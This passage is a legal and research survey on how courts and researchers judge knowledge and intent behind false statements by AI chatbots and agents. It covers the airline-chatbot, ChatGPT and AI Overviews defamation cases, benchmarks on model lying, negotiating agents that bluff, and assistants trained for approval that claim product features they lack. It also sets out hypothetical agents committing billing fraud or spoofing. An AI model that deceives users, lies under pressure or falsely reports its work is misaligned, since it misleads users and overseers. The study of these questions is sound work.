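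Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He thought that any reasonable trader who saw these prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that B2C2 should not keep its windfall merely because no human had been looking. His approach would be easier to apply to a machine-learning system because it does not depend on what any programmer foresaw. But it is an objective standard, based on how a hypothetical trader would have reacted.

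The majority's approach worked because Boonen had typed in the number 10 and could explain why. Nobody writes a language model's sentences, or even the rules that generate them. Developers choose the training data and rewards, and may never have imagined the false statement that results, but they know that their models sometimes produce convincing falsehoods. If that general knowledge were enough, they would count as knowing about every falsehood in advance. But if they had to foresee the particular falsehood, they would almost never have knowledge, however badly they had trained the model.

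The other parts of the rule also become uncertain. Boonen both wrote B2C2's software and helped run the company. An airline, by contrast, may have bought its website chatbot from a developer it has never met, so the business facing the claim and the people who trained the model may know quite different things. The moment of programming also has no clear equivalent, because the developer may retrain the model several times and the airline may add its own instructions. Thorley expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be "said to have a mind of its own". The next section considers several ways scholars have since proposed to do this.

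### Claims about generated text

Since 2024, courts and tribunals in several countries have applied quite different tests to false statements produced by chatbots and AI search tools.

| Case | Court and date | Claim | State of mind required | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia, February 2024 | Negligent misrepresentation | Lack of reasonable care | The customer won C$812.02, including interest and fees |
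| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, May 2025 | Defamation | At least negligence; for a public figure, knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard | OpenAI won without a trial |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | Filed in Ramsey County, Minnesota, March 2025; later moved to federal court | Defamation | Generally at least negligence for a private claimant | No reported ruling on liability |
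| Two publishers v. Google | Munich Regional Court I, May 2026 | Violation of a company's right to its reputation | None | Preliminary injunction; Google announced an appeal |

Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website after his grandmother died. According to its answer, he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But the answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found this remarkable. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the company was responsible for everything on it.

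Negligent misrepresentation requires carelessness but not dishonesty, so Rivers did not need to find that anyone had lied. He held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of its website more than another. The airline had given him no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision does not show whether the chatbot used a trained language model. A company that offers no evidence that it took care is in much the same position as one that is strictly liable. The ruling comes from a small claims tribunal and does not bind courts.

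In *Walters*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. The summary stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The real complaint did not involve him. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on several separate grounds, including that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT displayed warnings that it could make mistakes, and Riehl soon established that the accusation was false.

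Cason also found no evidence of negligence. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them, and Walters had not shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently. Walters argued that simply releasing a system known to make mistakes was negligent, but Cason thought this would make OpenAI liable for any error, no matter how much care it had taken.

Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to prove knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard, the standard applied in *St. Amant*. People at OpenAI knew that ChatGPT could produce false statements, but there was no evidence that anyone there knew of this one or had doubts about it. The court held that general knowledge of errors was not enough. This rule protects developers from liability for every mistake, but it also means that a public figure will rarely win a claim over the first appearance of a falsehood,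 since no employee reads an output before the user does.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has stronger evidence of harm. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, customers who cancelled contracts in late 2024 said Google searches had shown the company settling a lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. The state's attorney general had supposedly brought the suit, but the government had never sued Wolf River. Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) reports that the actual lawsuit was against several other solar companies.

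Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that the complaint alleges Google cited numerous sources, but that none of the linked sites supported the accusation. A person who cited pages they knew did not support a claim would fall under section 526(c) of the Restatement, which covers speakers who know they lack the basis they state. Wolf River does not have to prove such knowledge, but the links may have made the accusation more convincing.

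Other American claims against Google have at least survived its first attempt to have them dismissed. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to have Robby Starbuck's claim dismissed. In September, a federal judge in Illinois let James Keene, a self-described former FBI operative, proceed with part of his claim. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises the complaint he amended the following month, which alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. It also alleges that false statements about him continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google they were wrong.

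Keene has not yet proved any of this. If he does, he may have evidence that people at the company knew about a specific falsehood, which Walters lacked. In Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), two lawyers predict that courts will probably treat a failure to act after such a notice as evidence of reckless disregard. They also expect courts to consider whether a company was reckless in designing, training or deploying a model that was likely to generate false statements. Under the second approach, a claimant might not need to show that anyone knew about the particular output, although Walters lost on a similar argument about negligence.

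### The German ruling on AI Overviews

The Munich case began on 20 January 2026, when someone searched Google for a publisher's name together with the German word for a scam. The AI Overview opened with "yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to companies it had no connection with. The publisher and its subsidiary complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used, so they resubmitted the complaint through its online form. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search on 10 February still produced much the same text.

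Google argued that it was only displaying what others had written. German courts have long held that a search engine need not act against unlawful material until someone notifies it of an obvious violation. On 28 May, the regional civil court LG München I (2026) refused to extend that protection to the overviews. The summary had its own wording and structure, and some of its accusations appeared on none of the linked pages. One of its sources, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers. Google had introduced the system and it alone could influence the algorithms, so the judges treated the statements as Google's own.

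This form of liability does not depend on fault. The judges interpreted the overview as a reasonable reader would, whatever the speaker might have intended. They considered whether Google's duty to check should begin only after a complaint, but that rule would not have helped Google, which had received complaints and still had not compared the overview with its sources.

Google also had the burden of showing that the most damaging factual accusations were probably true, and customer reviews by unknown people were not enough. The publishers had the burden of proof on a less damaging statement, that they worked with a debt-collection agency, and they lost on that point.

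Google pointed out that its system now generated different text. The judges thought this did not protect the publishers enough, because the algorithms might produce the accusations again. They ordered Google not to repeat the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

Fault was irrelevant partly because the publishers wanted a court order to stop the false statements, which a court can grant without finding intent or negligence. German law generally requires one or the other before a court awards damages for the same kind of harm. The Munich test would give researchers a reasonable standard for deciding which outputs a developer must correct, but not for deciding whether a model had lied.

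The ruling is also preliminary. Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, Reuters), and no appeal decision appears to have followed by December. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees other German courts moving in the same direction under different laws. A Hamburg court applied similar personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication in September 2025. In May 2026 a higher court in Hamm reached a comparable result under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may therefore decide the issue first in that case. A Frankfurt court accepted in 2025 that Google could be liable in principle, but it rejected that particular claim because the overview was not false when read in full (PPC Land).

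### Company fault and the model's own state

The decision in *Moffatt* was based on the company's carelessness. Fault also mattered in *Walters*, although Cason's view of how a reader would understand the output was enough to decide the case. The Munich ruling depended on the effect of the words and on Google's control of the system that produced them.

The Georgia and Munich judges disagreed most clearly about warnings. Cason gave weight to ChatGPT's general warning that it could make mistakes. In Munich, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly, and the judges replied that a complete, confident answer gives readers no reason to check it. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) supports the Munich view with the example of a friend who confidently gives wrong directions to a restaurant and then adds that nobody is perfect, which does not excuse the mistake. But the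 facts of the cases differed, since Riehl was a journalist who checked the output and did not believe it, while Google's overviews reach people who may only glance at a search page.

These defamation cases are useful for comparing states of mind, but they differ from fraud cases because the plaintiff is the subject of the false statement, not someone who lost money by relying on it. Courts also set the fault requirement partly to protect free speech, which is why it is higher for public figures in the United States. *Moffatt* is closer to fraud because the customer relied on the answer and paid for a ticket, but he alleged only carelessness.

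None of these rulings examined what the model itself treated as true. Where fault mattered, the judges looked for it in the company and its staff. The Munich judges came nearest to discussing the system's own state when they weighed Google's freedom of expression. They gave it less weight because the opinion in the overview came from an algorithm and did not express any person's conviction. They reached this conclusion without evidence about the model's internal activity. Under *Derry v Peek*, asserting something without believing it is the essence of fraud, but the Munich judges treated the lack of belief only as a reason to give Google's free speech claim less weight.

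## Legal scholars on whether AI should be judged by mental states

In the chatbot cases, judges either looked for fault in a company or decided that fault was not required. Legal scholars disagree about whether the program's own state should also count. Some would judge only whether the people behind a program took reasonable care. Others would let courts treat a program's conduct as intentional without deciding whether it has a mind. A more traditional group looks for guilty knowledge in people, and warns that prosecutors and investors will often fail to find it.

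### Reasonable care in place of intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that today's programs do not have intentions the way people do. If liability depends on intention, a company might escape liability by giving a task to a program. They think nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one.

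Ayres and Balkin propose using two methods that courts already apply to people and companies. The first is to ascribe an intention. Courts sometimes do this, for example, by treating someone who knew that an injury was substantially certain to follow as if they had intended it. Ayres and Balkin would similarly presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is to measure conduct against an objective standard, whatever the person had in mind. When a claim against a human would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably. When the law already holds a human to a higher standard, as it does a financial adviser who owes a client the highest care, they would hold a company that uses a program for the same job to that standard too.

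A company could then be liable for a program's false statement even if an employee who made the same statement by honest mistake would not have committed fraud. Ayres and Balkin defend this difference by arguing that the best reasons for subjective tests are to protect human liberty and to avoid deterring innocent or valuable conduct. Someone who could be sued for any honest mistake about a politician might say nothing, which is why the test in *St. Amant* is so protective. A program has no political liberty and is not silenced by fear of a lawsuit.

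Ayres and Balkin give the example of a user who asks a language model to list somebody's crimes and gets invented offences and dates. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the model knew the list was false. They also reject a comparison with a careless journalist, because the law expects journalists to research a story before publishing it and models do not work that way. They compare the model to a badly designed product. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, test for defamatory output, build filters and keep them up to date. A warning to users would not excuse careless design.

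Two US senators proposed something similar for financial markets in December 2023. According to Ayres and Balkin, their bill would have removed the scienter requirement and made people strictly liable for breaches of securities law unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

The weak point in the argument from liberty is that liability can frighten the people who train a program, even if it cannot frighten the program. A developer worried about defamation claims might block every question about a named person's criminal record, and users would lose true answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin consider listeners' rights, but reply that the law does not protect a speaker who knowingly or recklessly defames a public figure just because an audience would like to hear it. That is true of malicious speakers, but the subjective test exists mainly for speakers who make honest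 mistakes, and listeners benefit from the open discussion it protects. A negligence standard limits the problem because a careful developer is not liable, but developers cannot be sure in advance what a court will consider careful.

### Intent as a tool for assigning responsibility

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that it does not matter whether programs really have intentions, because legal intent was never simply a description of somebody's mind. They cite *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Criminal courts infer purpose from circumstances, and companies can have legal intentions without having minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that judges should ask whether treating a program's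 conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the rule they are applying.

They propose five factors for answering that question.

| Factor | What favours treating the conduct as intentional |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chooses means or strategies that nobody specified |
| Goal persistence | It adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing the same objective |
| Inducement of reliance | Its design predictably inspires trust or emotional attachment |
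| Opacity | Even its designers cannot explain or reconstruct its behaviour |
| Deployment context | It works in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people |

The same system could meet the threshold for a civil claim but not for a crime. Gervais and Nay consider this an advantage because civil and criminal law have different purposes.

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to test whether AI agents show the autonomy and persistence that courts associate with intent. In the first, which ran for 50 trials, an agent had to build a small web service with a login system while dealing with missing software, file permission errors, network port conflicts and corrupted settings. It never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it rarely just repeated a failed command. It succeeded more often when all four problems occurred together than when the problems were mild. Gervais and Nay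 think this is because small fixes were useless against all four, so the agent abandoned the failing tools and tried something new, such as another programming language.

Courts infer purpose from this kind of behaviour in people. But the agent's instructions stated the objective from the start, so the experiment mostly shows that the agent kept following them under difficult conditions. The experiment is weak evidence about goals that nobody gave the agent, such as misleading a user.

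The second experiment is closer to fraud. Two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions. One tried to keep the price down and obtain the source code, while the other tried to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Every session ended in agreement, typically in less than half the permitted rounds. The agents bluffed without being told to, claiming budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their objectives.

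Gervais and Nay call this strategic deception. An agent that states a budget limit it was never given has no basis for the claim. If it also registered that it had no basis, it would be in much the same position as the homeowner under section 526(c) who invents a builder's inspection. The experiment did not test whether the agent registered this, and an agent that had only learned how human negotiators talk could produce the same sentences. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also built and ran both experiments and made a preliminary evaluation of the results with little human steering, which is another reason to repeat them.

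One objection is that a program with legally recognised intentions is in effect a legal person. Gervais and Nay reply that courts would attribute intent for one rule at a time, would give the program no rights, and would hold people or companies responsible for what it did. They point out that owners can be liable for an animal they know to be dangerous without a court having to decide what the animal intended.

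That reply is convincing, but it makes "intent" mean much less than it usually does. Only autonomy and persistence describe how the system pursues an aim. The other factors concern its effect on users, how much investigators can reconstruct, and where someone chose to deploy it. The opacity factor makes a system's conduct easier to treat as intentional when nobody can explain it. This may be a fair way to stop companies from benefiting from their own ignorance, but the lack of an explanation is not evidence that the system was trying to do anything.

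Other scholars have tried to define the mental states more directly. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch (2020) considered machine knowledge in terms of practical certainty, which is the Model Penal Code's test for knowing that a result will follow. On that approach, a coding assistant would know about a test failure if it treated the failure as practically certain, but not if it considered the failure only somewhat more likely than not. Hal Ashton (2021) proposed definitions of algorithmic intent that separate the results an algorithm aims at from those it only foresees. For example, a false report might be a means of getting a high score from a rater, or a foreseen side effect of writing quickly.

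Unlike the opacity factor, definitions of this kind give researchers something to look for in the model, which may turn out to be absent. Measuring it is difficult because a model's stated confidence, the probabilities it assigns to possible answers and its actions may suggest different degrees of certainty, and a definition of knowledge does not settle which to trust.

### Fault in the people behind an opaque system

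Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, would look for intent only in people, because machines have none, and explains why this worked for older software. Michael Coscia was the first person convicted of "spoofing", which means placing orders to move a price while intending to cancel them. Much of the evidence came from his programmer, who testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy". A system that learns its own strategy may contain no such instruction, and its designer may be unable to give comparable testimony.

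Bathaee imagines a neural network trained to trade shares at a profit, with access to prices, business news and a Twitter account. It learns to repost news stories around the time of its trades, and to place orders and quickly withdraw them. One share price then collapses and the system makes money. Investors sue for securities fraud, alleging that some of the reposted statements were false. The designer replies, truthfully, that the only instruction was to make a profit and that the reposting came as a surprise. Bathaee thinks a claimant who must prove that the designer intended the effect on the market will almost never win, because failing to forbid the conduct is likely to be only negligence.

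A similar problem affects statements of opinion. Suppose a bank uses AI to value the houses behind a mortgage investment, and the values are wrong. The bank can nearly always say that it sincerely believed the output of a carefully designed system. Bathaee concludes from *Omnicare* that investors who sued would rarely win. However, under the same decision, a bank that published the valuations without testing the system might be liable for misleading investors about their basis, even if nobody could explain how the system reached any of them.

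How badly intent tests fail depends on the kind of opacity. Bathaee calls a system a strong black box if nobody can work out how it reached a decision, even by analysing its outputs afterwards. With a weak black box, investigators can probe the system and roughly rank the information that influenced it. Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. Existing intent tests would still apply, to some extent, where a person uses AI as one part of a decision. Where a system acts alone, liability would depend on how transparent it was, what limits its creators or users had set, and how closely they monitored it. Bathaee rejects strict liability because people cannot take precautions against results they cannot foresee.

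Human fault is harder to establish in criminal law, because negligence is rarely enough. *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) describes a struggling hospital that uses an AI agent to bill the government, with instructions to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law. After several months, the agent concludes that the hospital needs more money to survive and starts assigning false billing codes that raise the government's payments. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who acts "knowingly and willfully". No employee knew about the codes, so the staff were negligent at worst. The hospital is also hard to convict, because a company's criminal intent usually has to come from particular employees.

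In the other example, a trading firm forbids its agent to break securities law, but the agent's training material includes a version of the US Code from before 2010, when Congress explicitly outlawed spoofing. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it widely without any person knowing, as in the hospital example.

Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to turn to civil statutes in the meantime, some of which allow double or triple damages. Legislatures could later lower the required mental state to negligence, or make more corporate officers liable without fault, as federal food and drug law already does for misdemeanours.

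Gervais and Nay think the gap is smaller than this suggests, because a person can be reckless in deploying a system without foreseeing the exact harm. Developers know that agents find unexpected ways to reach their goals. If they release one into finance or health care without proper safeguards, they may be consciously disregarding a substantial risk. If they refuse to run readily available stress tests, a court might find them willfully blind. The recklessness argument has some force for Bathaee's trading program. Recklessness can be enough for securities fraud, and someone who connects a profit-seeking system to a public Twitter account and never reads the posts may have been reckless.

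The argument from willful blindness is weaker. A company that skips a stress test to save money, with no definite suspicion about what the test would find, meets neither requirement in *Global-Tech*.

Lowering the mental state required for a crime also raises the concern about liberty again, because a court could send the hospital manager to prison, and the manager has freedom to protect even if programs may not. Peterson and Nolette note that US constitutional law generally forbids serious criminal punishment without some personal blame. The argument from liberty therefore supports Ayres and Balkin's objective standards much better when a company has to pay compensation than when a person faces prison.

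### Comparing a model with a human

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes giving AI agents legal duties but not rights, and requiring people who build or use agents in some settings to ensure that the agents follow the law. This proposal requires deciding what counts as a breach when a duty depends on a state of mind.

O'Keefe's group suggests several kinds of evidence of an AI agent's mental state. A court could adopt a rule that an agent "knows" any information in its input, much as the law assumes that a company knows what is in its own records. It could also examine the agent's instructions, training and chain of thought, the intermediate text a model generates while working on a problem. Interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, might eventually show whether the model had foreseen a consequence. The group would let judges and juries weigh this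 evidence together, as they do with the circumstances of a human defendant.

The input rule is simple to apply but would lead to too many findings of knowledge, because a speaker can have information without using it, as the directors did in *Derry*. If an agent writes in its chain of thought that its action will produce a particular result, that is good evidence that it foresaw the result. But researchers are unsure how accurately a chain of thought reflects the process behind an answer, so O'Keefe's group warns against treating the absence of guilty "thoughts" as proof of innocence.

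If none of this evidence is good enough, they would remove the mental state from the test. A court could then find a breach if an agent made a false written statement to obtain someone's property and a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. They suggest marking the new offence with an asterisk, as "deceptive business practice*", to distinguish it from the human crime.

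Ketan Ramakrishnan uses the comparison between AI and humans to define what developers owe the public. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that doubts about machine intention are unfounded, because an agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Ramakrishnan still agrees with Ayres and Balkin that courts should ultimately judge the developer's conduct.

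A hypothetical about a parrot illustrates the gap in present law. Suppose a famous stock trader lets a trained parrot escape, and someone loses money buying shares because of clever-sounding things it says about the market. The trader owes nothing, even if the loss was foreseeable, because people generally have no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. Touche escaped the negligence claim in *Ultramares* for a similar reason. Now suppose a user tells an AI agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent does so by defrauding a stranger. Under the orthodox rules, a developer who carelessly released that agent would also owe the stranger nothing.

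Ramakrishnan finds this unacceptable and would impose a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release agents whose conduct would be a crime or an intentional civil wrong if a comparable human did the same. New York's highest court accepted a related idea when it let a claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, because the bank knew or should have known that he was a special risk. New York's RAISE Act already applies a similar comparison to the most serious harms. It requires large developers to have safety plans that cover, among other things, a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.

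Comparing an AI's conduct to a human's is easiest when the conduct itself reveals a purpose. If an AI agent hires a hitman, almost any human who did the same would be committing a crime. A false statement is harder to judge because it can be a lie or an honest mistake. Whether "all the tests pass" would be wrongful from a human depends on what that human knew. When describing a fraudulent model, Ramakrishnan imagines "a human with the requisite mental state", which assumes the element in dispute. O'Keefe's group avoids that assumption by using the expectations of a reasonable person, but the result is close to a negligence test. Either approach could make developers more careful, but neither helps establish what a model treated as true.

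### From liability to testing

Labelling a model's output doesn't imprison anyone or restrict anyone's freedom to speak, so the argument from liberty gives a tester no reason to require proof of knowledge before recording a false statement. O'Keefe's group argues that public policy should focus more on whether agents make harmful false statements than on whether they are morally culpable. A tester who only wants to measure how often a model misleads people can accept that and use an objective standard like those in the "Truthful AI" proposal discussed later.

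A tester who wants to correct the model has another reason to ask what it knew, because a lie and an error need different remedies. Ramakrishnan's example of a poisonous mushroom shows why. A user asks whether a mushroom is safe, the model wrongly answers yes, and the user becomes seriously ill. The model may have invented the answer or retrieved it from a faulty database that the developer supplied. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be absurd for the developer's liability to depend on this difference.

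The difference matters for repairing the model, however, because the developer has to correct the database in one case and get the model to check its answers or admit uncertainty in the other. Alternatively, the model may have treated the mushroom as poisonous and still answered yes, because training had rewarded reassuring answers. The developer would then have to change what the training rewards, since better information about mushrooms would not help.

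The same applies to Peterson and Nolette's examples. The trading agent has an outdated view of the law, which a current copy of the US Code might correct. If the hospital's agent treats its billing codes as false and uses them to raise money, teaching it more about billing could make its fraud harder to detect. Errors of ignorance should become rarer as models gain knowledge and ability, but there is no reason to expect lies to become rarer too.

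Ayres and Balkin's presumption would not help a tester distinguish an invented answer from a deliberate falsehood. It would treat the model as intending every foreseeable consequence, and both foreseeably mislead users. Persistence is the most useful of Gervais and Nay's factors. A tester could remove the possible sources of honest error one at a time, by correcting the database or putting the right answer in plain view, and see whether the model still gives the false answer. Testers should give opacity no weight, because a tester who cannot explain an output has learned nothing about its cause.

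Bathaee's warning about black boxes also applies less strongly in a laboratory, where researchers can rerun a language model with one detail changed. A model they can test this way is not a strong black box in Bathaee's sense, although the results may still have several explanations.

The concern about chilled speech still applies in another form. If developers penalise every false statement equally, including those for which the model had good evidence, they may teach it to hedge or refuse when it could have given a true and useful answer. Although the model loses no liberty, this deprives users of information, an interest that Ayres and Balkin dismissed too quickly in their discussion of listeners. Developers already measure how often their models refuse acceptable requests.

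Testers could borrow a procedural idea from Ramakrishnan's work. When a model does something that would be seriously unlawful if a human did it, a court could treat this as a malfunction and let the injured person's case go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Similarly, testers could start investigating a model after a harmful false statement, without first showing that the model represented the statement as false. Unlike a jury, which could find against the developer without learning why the model malfunctioned, testers would have to keep investigating until they found the cause.

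Developers may be reluctant to start such investigations. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages companies from looking for harms and disclosing them, because what they find can become evidence against them. This is especially true of tests of model knowledge, since a developer who finds that a model misreports failures it has detected can no longer claim to have been unaware of it. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could provide for extra damages when a company harms someone and has not hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk.

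## Experiments on false and baseless claims by models

Testers have to decide how much a model must have known for its statement to count as a lie. Researchers rarely describe this as choosing a legal standard, but their definitions differ in much the same way as the legal standards of actual knowledge, lack of an honest belief, and constructive knowledge.

### The knowledge that each definition requires

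A formal definition by Ward and colleagues (2023) comes closest to *Derry v Peek*. As Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *From Imitation to Introspection*, restate it, one agent deceives another about a statement when three conditions hold:

1. The first agent intentionally brings about the second agent's decision.
2. The second agent believes the statement.
3. The statement is false, and the first agent does not believe that it is true.

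Like Lord Herschell's test, the last condition covers both a speaker who thinks the statement is false and one who has no view on whether it is true. The first condition resembles the rule that a fraudulent speaker must intend the listener to act on the statement.

The definition bases belief on behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false. Suppose a coding assistant would publish its changes after seeing the tests pass and keep working after seeing one fail. If it publishes them now, it counts as believing that the tests pass. An assistant that would publish either way has no belief about whether they pass, so a false report from it meets the third condition whatever its log contains. It would count as deceiving only if it also had the required intention. Intention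 also depends on behaviour. An agent intends an outcome if it would switch to another course of action that also produced the outcome and served it at least as well.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* requires less for deception. It counts a model's output as deceptive if the output communicates the opposite of a truth available from the model's training data or context, and if a trusting listener who acted on it would help the model achieve the goal in its instructions. This definition is closer to constructive knowledge, because a fact can be available to a model that cannot retrieve it. It is broader in one respect, since constructive knowledge covers only what a person should have found out.

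Two other definitions require more. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent that someone accept it as true. *Telling FIBS* (2026) looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. It does not require intent or cover misleading truths. It treats a model's training history as one ground for crediting the model with a belief. If a model predicts a training text well, and could do so only by absorbing a certain fact, it counts as believing that fact. A court might similarly infer that an employee knew a rule because they got a perfect score in an exam on it. However, the directors in *Derry* show that someone can know a fact without having it in mind when speaking.

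| Definition | What the model must know or believe | Nearest legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | It does not believe the statement | No honest belief (*Derry v Peek*) |
| *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* | The truth is available in its training data or context | Constructive knowledge |
| Ren and colleagues | It consistently believes something else | Actual knowledge |
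| *Telling FIBS* | It believes that the statement is false | Actual knowledge |

How many false claims count as lies or deception depends on the definition. Suppose a model invents the warranty period of a product it knows nothing about, and gives a different answer each time someone asks. It has no stable belief to contradict, so it is not lying under the MASK definition, but it may still be deceiving the customer under Ward and colleagues' definition.

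### Misreported choices in a game

The experiment in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* provides better evidence of knowledge than the paper's definition of deception requires. Each of 18 models played a game in which two players choose between options A and B. The model chose first and then sent the other player a message. A message announcing the opposite choice therefore contradicted the model's own choice, which was very recent in its context.

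Nobody told the models to deceive. In the main version, called Matching Pennies, one player gains at the other's expense, so a misleading message might benefit the sender. The researchers compared this with a game in which every outcome was worth zero points, and with a version of Matching Pennies in which the other player had already chosen when the message arrived. Each model played each version 144 times. Eleven of the 18 models misreported their choice significantly more often in the main version than in the zero-point game. The same eleven also misreported more often in the main version than when the other player had already chosen. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the effect of the payoffs remained significant in only four models.

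The highest rate of misreporting in Matching Pennies was about 50%, which a model would also reach by choosing its messages with a coin toss. But with a coin toss, the rate would not depend on whether the message could make a difference. For models whose rate did depend on this, the experiment helps rule out the kind of accidental deceit in Shkolnikov's coin-flipping program.

The study does not establish that the models aimed to create a false belief. They may have learned from human writing that players bluff in competitive games. The study compares the models' behavior to that of birds that feign injury, which can mislead a predator without thinking about what it believes. A reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced misreporting in eight models.

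### Statements compared with elicited beliefs

MASK is a benchmark, a standard set of tests, with 1,500 examples. Each concerns a factual question with a known answer, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020. Ren and colleagues first give the model a "pressure prompt", a realistic task in which the truth is inconvenient, such as writing a press statement. They then ask the question neutrally three times. If it is a yes-or-no question, they add two indirect questions. Another language model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares the answer given under pressure with the neutral one.

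A model has lied if it gives the right answer when asked neutrally but the wrong one under pressure. If it believes the falsehood it repeats under pressure, it is inaccurate but honest. Among ten well-known models of early 2025, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs but to be less honest. This supports the view that lies need not become rarer as models make fewer errors out of ignorance.

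In MASK, Ren and colleagues do not count a response as a lie if the model evades the question or has no consistent belief. This avoids treating honest confusion as lying, but it also excludes the indifferent speaker, whom Herschell would have held liable. MASK's figures therefore measure lying with something close to actual knowledge and would miss much of what a court would call recklessness.

One part of the benchmark relies on a weaker test. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes a group of examples in which the model privately receives specific facts and is encouraged to give the user a false account. These examples have no neutral questions because the facts are already in the model's input. Like the input rule that O'Keefe's group suggested for courts, the test therefore relies on the assumption that a model knows whatever it has just received.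 It also mainly measures obedience. An employee who lies on a manager's orders is still lying, but the lie reveals little about what the employee would do unprompted.

MASK does not test for intent. Ren and colleagues instead built it into the scenarios by choosing tasks whose output could plausibly mislead someone. The neutral questions also come from a separate conversation, while under *Schutte* the speaker's belief at the time of the statement is decisive. The researchers reduced this problem by avoiding prompts that offered supposed new evidence, which might change the model's beliefs.

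To check its labels, MASK asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied in answers it had given under pressure. Its replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had classed as honest or lying. This supports the labels, but a model can recognise on rereading that an answer is false even if that recognition played no part in producing it. Hand labels on a sample of 150 examples give separate support, agreeing with the automated result 86.4% of the time.

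### A shopping assistant trained for approval

MASK applies pressure through the prompt. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined pressure from training. In their marketplace task, an assistant helps a shopper choose among three products. The shopper can see only the prices, while the assistant also has a list of product features. The shopper wants a particular feature, and the researchers varied what the assistant knew about it for the cheapest product:

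- Positive: the list showed that the product had the feature.
- Unknown: the list gave no information about it.
- Negative: the list showed that the feature was missing or unsuitable.

They chose the cheapest product because a shopper would be happiest to find the feature there, which gave the assistant a reason to say it was present. They made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, one for each condition, for a total of 3,600. Another language model judged whether the assistant claimed the feature was present, claimed it was absent, or left the matter uncertain.

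The researchers tested two small models, Llama-3-8b and Llama-2-7b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model claimed the feature was present.

| Condition | Llama-3-8b before RLHF | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before RLHF | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Unknown | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
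| Negative | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

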